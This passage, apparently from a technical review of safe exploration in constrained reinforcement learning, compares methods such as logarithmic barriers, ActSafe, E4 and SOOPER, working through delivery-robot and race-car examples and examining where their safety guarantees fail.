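All these algorithms keep separate counts for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with camera images. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead adjust the parameters of a policy directly. They add a logarithmic barrier to the reward, so that the agent maximises

J_r(π) + η ln(d − J_c(π)),

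where η is a small positive number. As the expected cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls without end, so steps that are small enough never cross it. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, which means that the first policy must already be strictly within the limit.

For the two routes, the best policy under the barrier earns η points less than the best policy within the limit and stays 0.00475η below the limit.

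| η | Collision rate | Reward per delivery | Deliveries to measure the remaining margin with a typical error of half its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 6.74 | about 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00495 | 6.83 | about 8.7 million |

Staying within the limit while learning takes more samples, because the agent has to estimate how far it is from the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that their method stays within the limit throughout learning and comes within ε of the best reward after a number of samples of order ε⁻⁶. A leading method without this guarantee needs about ε⁻⁴. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples with their method, compared with about 16 times as many with the other. Their proof requires conditions on how the parameters affect the policy and on the size of the approximation errors.

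### Extending safety to similar states and policies

Another approach is to assume that risk changes gradually. Murali and colleagues describe each state by a safety value g(s), which must stay above a threshold h. They assume that the values of two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, for a known constant L. If measurements show that g(s′) is at least l, then any state s with

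l − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

is also safe. The agent can therefore certify places it has never visited. It also requires a safe path to each new state and a safe path back, as Moldovan and Abbeel did.

In one test, a simulated rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees on real Martian terrain data. The safety value was minus the tangent of the slope, and the assumed Lipschitz constant L was 0.08 per grid cell. If a cell's slope is known to be at most 20 degrees, every cell within 2.4 cells of it counts as safe, because (tan 29° − tan 20°)/0.08 is about 2.4. But if the true constant at a crater's edge is 0.3, a cell two steps away could have a slope of 44 degrees.

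In a single map, the rover entered no unsafe cells using Murali and colleagues' method and one using an older method, a difference too small to rank the methods. They report 1,979 certified states for their method and 674 for the older one, but the grid they describe has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct cells.

As and colleagues apply the same idea to whole policies. Their method, ActSafe, starts from a set of policies known to be safe and learns a model of the environment that includes its own uncertainty. For each policy π′ in the set, it calculates the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data. A new policy π joins the set if

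worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D is an upper bound on the extra cost of using π instead of π′. It grows with the difference between the two policies' actions.

ActSafe first runs the safe policies whose outcomes the model predicts with the least certainty. This improves the model and enlarges the set of policies known to be safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe starts pursuing the reward. As and colleagues argue that methods that pursue reward from the beginning, including some that use logarithmic barriers, can get stuck on a mediocre policy. A better policy may lie outside the current safe set, and the agent may never collect the data needed to reach it.

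For rare incidents, the formula for D allows almost no expansion of the safe set. One of its terms is the difference in actions times the number of steps times the largest cost per step, summed over all steps. With 240 steps and a margin of 0.004, the average difference in actions, multiplied by the smoothness constant of the environment and divided by the size of its random noise, must be below about 7 in 100 million. ActSafe's practical version uses neural networks and does not calculate the safe set in this way. As and colleagues report that it had significantly fewer violations than other methods in Safety Gym and similar tasks, which is weaker than the theorem's result of zero violations.

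### Returning to safety in time

An agent can also explore more boldly if it has a rule for when to stop. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) divides states into known ones, where the agent has tried every action often, and unknown ones. In unknown states, the agent chooses the action it has tried least. When it risks exceeding its cost budget, an escape policy takes it back to the known states as quickly as possible. The algorithm plans this escape for the worst environment consistent with the data.

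The agent must be able to take at least one action in an unknown state without risking going over its budget, so the highest possible expected cost of a single action must be no greater than the budget. This is realistic for costs such as energy or wear, which build up gradually. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, because an untried action might be certain to cause a collision. Its highest possible expected cost is therefore 1, which is 200 times the limit.

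### SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues developed SOOPER to bring a similar switch to neural networks and physical robots. The designer provides a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent then models the environment with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that make separate predictions, and uses the disagreement σ between those predictions as its measure of uncertainty.

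To predict the cost of an action followed by the fallback policy, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(s_t, a_t) + λσ(s_t, a_t) ) ].

Like the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, this prediction is meant to be too high where data are scarce. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost of the episode so far and compares the total with the limit:

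past cost + γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) < d.

The agent takes the action if the inequality holds and otherwise follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 25, the past cost is 15 and the predicted further cost is 6. With an uncertainty penalty of 3, the total is 24, so the agent takes the action. With a penalty of 5, the total is 26, so it switches to the fallback policy.

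The agent improves its policy in episodes simulated by the learned model. Whenever the real robot would switch to the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely do better. A bonus proportional to σ encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. SOOPER can explore, expand the range of safe behaviour and pursue the reward at the same time, whereas ActSafe may earn very little reward during its first phase.

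#### The safety theorem and rare incidents

Wendl and colleagues state two theorems. The first is that every policy meets the limit on expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires smooth costs and dynamics, Gaussian noise, a model whose error margins contain the truth, and a fallback policy that is safe under every plausible model. The second is that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the model learns quickly enough.

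The check does not fully support the first theorem when incidents are rare and random. Suppose the fallback policy never causes a collision, while the learned policy has a collision probability of 0.0049 at every step. At the first step, the past cost is 0 and the predicted cost is 0.0049, so the robot continues. Both values stay the same until a collision occurs, so the robot keeps passing the check. Over 240 steps, it has a 69 percent chance of a collision. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost is about 0.32, or 64 times the limit.

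The proof treats an episode with a switch and an episode without one as separate cases, each with an expected cost below the limit. But chance decides which case occurs, because the robot switches after bad luck, when the cost is already high, and takes new risks after good luck. Deducting the predicted extra risk of every step already taken, instead of the incidents that happened, would close this gap in the proof.

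The same check is too strict for a single large risk. In the two-route example, the predicted cost of the fast route is 0.02 even with a perfect model, so the robot always falls back to the slow route and gives up 0.84 points per delivery. The second theorem does not cover this example because it assumes continuous actions and smooth costs. A check on individual actions cannot find the mixture of routes that earns the most points within the limit.

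Both problems are less serious when costs build up over many steps, because the past cost then shows how much of the allowance the agent has used. Most of the experiments had costs of this kind.

#### Simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including navigation, walking and driving. They trained the fallback policy in one version of each simulator and continued learning in another with different physical properties, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Among the methods that also did so, none consistently earned more reward. SOOPER also met the limit when it used camera images to swing up a pole on a moving cart, and in a navigation task where the fallback policy was trained on two million recorded steps.

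Each cost measurement was an average over 128 episodes, which is enough for these tasks but not for a limit as strict as the delivery robot's.

The physical test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving the arena. The cost of a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy. In five training runs, SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. It also succeeded with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. Because the car learned on the track, the test provides direct evidence about safe exploration, though from only one machine and one task.

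In further tests on a navigation task with a smaller goal, a fallback policy that only applied the brakes kept the robot safe, but learning was slower. Policies trained from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A fallback policy that already contains some knowledge of the task therefore also guides exploration. In the pole and race-car simulations, costs remained higher if simulated episodes did not end at the switch to the fallback policy, because the agent never learned that its plans would trigger the switch.

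### Safe updates for a humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* controls each change to the policy instead of each action. Let x be the estimated excess over the limit, which is negative for a safe policy, and let g be the estimated direction in which the parameters would have to change to increase it fastest. The algorithm chooses the change ξ closest to the one that would improve the reward most, subject to

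αx + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0.

The term g·ξ is the predicted increase in the excess. A policy below the limit may use only part of its remaining margin in one update, and a policy above the limit must reduce its excess. The positive numbers α and β control how fast this happens.

If the first policy is safe, every later policy exceeds the limit by at most an amount that combines the bias of the estimates with their sampling error. More episodes per update reduce the sampling error but not the bias. Even at best, the guarantee therefore allows a small violation unless the designer tightens the limit by the same amount. The confidence also falls with every update. If each update has a probability δ̄ of a bad estimate, the guarantee for K updates holds with probability 1 − Kδ̄. With δ̄ = 0.001, that is 90 percent after 100 updates and zero after 1,000. The designer can compensate by making δ̄ smaller.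 Keeping 95 percent confidence over 10,000 updates instead of 1,000 takes only about a fifth more episodes per update.

Unlike the other methods, this one has a guarantee when the starting policy is unsafe. The initial excess shrinks by a fixed factor at each update until it reaches the same bound. If it shrinks by 1 percent each time, a robot that starts on the fast route goes from an excess of 0.015 to about 0.00045, plus the error bound, after 350 updates. The robot would still collide too often during those updates.

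The experiments trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly to changing targets between obstacles. In the squatting task, the robot had to keep its base at least 40 centimetres above the ground. The method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about the same as PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty did equally well, but the right penalty differed greatly between tasks.

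All the learning took place in simulation, so the hardware tests show that the results can transfer to real machines, but not that a real robot could learn safely. Limiting the probability of harm directly also tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was too sparse, so the researchers used a smoothed cost that begins to rise as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

### If the assumptions are wrong

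Every one of these guarantees can fail if the designer is wrong about the initial policy or the uncertainty. The consequences differ:

| Method | Initial or fallback policy is unsafe | Uncertainty estimate is too small |
|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | It runs at the start of every episode, for a shrinking share of the time | The linear program can choose an unsafe policy |
| OptPess-LP | It can run in every episode | The linear program can choose an unsafe policy |
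| Logarithmic barrier | The barrier is undefined | An update can cross the limit |
| ActSafe | It never leaves the safe set | Unsafe policies can join the set |
| SOOPER | Every switch leads to an unsafe policy | The switch can come too late or not at all |
| Humanoid and drone study | The excess shrinks over many updates | More excess can remain than the bound allows |

OptPess-LP can fail badly if the designer underestimates the collision rate of π₀. Suppose the designer believes the rate is 0.001, but it is actually 0.02. The algorithm runs π₀ until its raised cost falls below 0.003. The raised cost is almost certain to stay above the true rate of 0.02, so the robot would keep using π₀ throughout learning and collide at four times the permitted rate. The mistake would be visible in the data, but the algorithm has no step for acting on it.

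The designer can test the fallback policy before learning begins, though the robot may collide during the test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the policy's collision rate is below 0.003, which leaves some margin for exploration, the robot must complete 998 deliveries without a collision. The slow route would pass this test only 37 percent of the time. For SOOPER, testing from the usual starting points is also not enough, because the robot may switch to the fallback policy in the middle of a manoeuvre that the fallback policy would never have begun.

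Wendl and colleagues examined some of these risks. They tried three fallback policies with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER met the limit with all of them. It also did so when random disturbances changed each command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the fallback policies had been trained without disturbances. All of these policies were cautious enough to be safe, so the tests show that SOOPER can meet the limit with an overcautious fallback policy, but not whether it can do so with an unsafe one.

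They also found that SOOPER satisfied the constraint more consistently with a larger λ. Raising λ helps if σ is too small by a constant factor, but not if all the networks in the ensemble miss the same danger, such as a glass door that appears in none of the training data. Their predictions then agree and σ is close to zero, so raising λ has as little effect as raising the multiplier in Shmueli and Shperberg's counterexample. A fallback policy trained in a simulator without glass doors would also miss the danger, so the robot could hit the door even if it switched to that policy in time.
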